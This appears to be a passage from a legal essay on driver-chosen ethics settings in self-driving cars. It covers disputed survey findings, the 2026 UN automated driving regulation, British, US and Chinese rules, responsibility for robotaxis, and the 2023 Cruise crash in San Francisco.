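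The two sides also disagree about what the public wants. Paulo and Kirchmair report that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6% of participants wanted cars to save more lives and 17.9% wanted equal treatment. Hölzer says the study's supplementary data show the reverse. A 2024 chapter by Paulo and colleagues gives the same figures as the book, but some of its other details support those figures and others support Hölzer. In the first study, 60% chose to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. Stating in the second study that people would die made participants more willing to spare the child, so a rise from 60% to 81.6% seems more likely than a fall to 17.9%. But Paulo and colleagues also write that participants largely preferred equality on every feature except obedience to the law, which fits Hölzer's reading.

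If Hölzer is right, Kirchmair loses much of his evidence that the public objects to the German Act's lack of a rule on the number of people harmed. His argument from the state's duty to protect life does not depend on that evidence.

### The new UN regulation

In June 2026 countries agreed on a broader UN regulation for automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety data for regulators. It expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month. But the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It won't become law if more than a fifth of them object.

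According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and its safety case. A safety case is a documented argument that the system is safe, so a manufacturer that wanted to offer a dial would presumably have to defend every setting on it.

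Comparing a self-driving car with a competent human driver would not by itself rule out a selfish setting. In the invented country from earlier, selfish settings would cause 20 extra deaths a year, but the cars would still be far safer than human drivers. Average safety can't show whether those extra deaths were fair, which is why the EU's separate rule about people outside the car matters so much to driver choice.

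### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar comparison. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. The Act does not mention driver-chosen ethics settings. Their legality would depend on the principles and on the officials who apply them, and a selfish setting could again pass a test of average safety.

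The Act also creates a new legal role, the user-in-charge, for a person who could take control but is not driving. She is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a government-authorised company takes responsibility instead. The immunity makes sense because she does not control the driving. But if she had turned a dial towards egoism, she would have controlled the decision that killed somebody, and a court might have to decide whether the immunity still covered her. A British law from 2018 makes the insurer compensate victims first, so their families would not have to wait for the court's decision.

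Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on crash dilemmas in the United States as of 2023. Arizona's 2021 law, for example, requires a driverless car to obey traffic law and, if its system fails, to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, but has no rule on whom the car should protect. In January 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on a draft UN technical regulation that is separate from the one now awaiting objections. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes the draft's requirements for driving performance, testing, safety cases and monitoring, and explains that the United States would still have to adopt them through its own procedures.

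American manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards instead of applying for type-approval. This probably makes a driver-set rule easier to sell in the United States than in Europe, at least until a car using one kills someone. A jury could then find that the setting made the car defective, or that the owner was negligent in choosing it. Lin's warning that manufacturers would be held responsible for the settings they offer matters most there, because courts rather than regulators would judge those settings first.

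China is preparing its own rules. According to the GlobalAutoRegs reports, its delegate said in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the same UN technical draft but adds more detailed provisions. It is unclear from her account whether a driver-set rule would be lawful in China.

### Robotaxis and the missing driver

All the arguments about driver choice assume that the same person owns the car, rides in it and picks its setting. In a robotaxi, the owner, the rider and whoever picks the setting may be three different parties. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling driverless rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and other American cities, and the Chinese company Baidu was doing the same in Wuhan.

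Under the EU rules, several people can share the driver's old role. The rules require an operating manual that covers the owner, the transport service operator, an on-board operator if there is one, and a remote operator who may step in. Passengers must be able to ask the car to stop. A remote operator may be able to help a car that is stuck, but neither the operator nor a passenger could choose between two pedestrians in half a second.

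If the company running a robotaxi service picks the ethics setting, it is in the same legal position as the programmer in Contissa and colleagues' analysis. The company is in no danger, so it can't claim self-preservation. Where the necessity defence doesn't cover people who rescue others, the company has no defence for ranking its passengers above pedestrians. It also has a commercial reason to favour its passengers, who are its customers. The European rule against subordinating people outside the car is therefore at least as important for robotaxis as for private cars.

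A company could instead let riders choose in its app. The rider is the person in danger, so she could try to plead necessity. But Millar's standard of informed consent would be hard to meet in the seconds before a taxi ride, and two strangers sharing a car might want opposite settings. When the car is driving empty to its next customer, it has no rider to protect. German and EU law give priority to human life, so the car should hit a wall rather than a person.

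A court would also need to know which setting was active and who had chosen it. The EU rules require the car to record the start of an emergency manoeuvre, the time and place, and the software version, but they do not list an ethics setting among the recorded data. A regulator that allowed riders or owners to choose would have to add the setting to that list, or a company and its customer could each blame the other.

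A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how responsibility can fall on a company even when no one has chosen a victim. The newsletter Union Press recounts that another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her twenty feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and by December 2024 General Motors had effectively closed the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. These events don't fully support Union Press's conclusion that the law holds the company responsible because there is nobody in the car to blame. Suspending a permit is not the same as finding a company liable, and the other vehicle's driver may also have been at fault.

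Moving to the roadside after a collision is normally a sensible instruction, but here following it injured someone trapped under the car. No ethics setting would have prevented this, because the software was not choosing between people. Cruise wrote the instruction and put the car on the road, so it would have had to answer for the dragging even if a rider had set the dial to full altruism.
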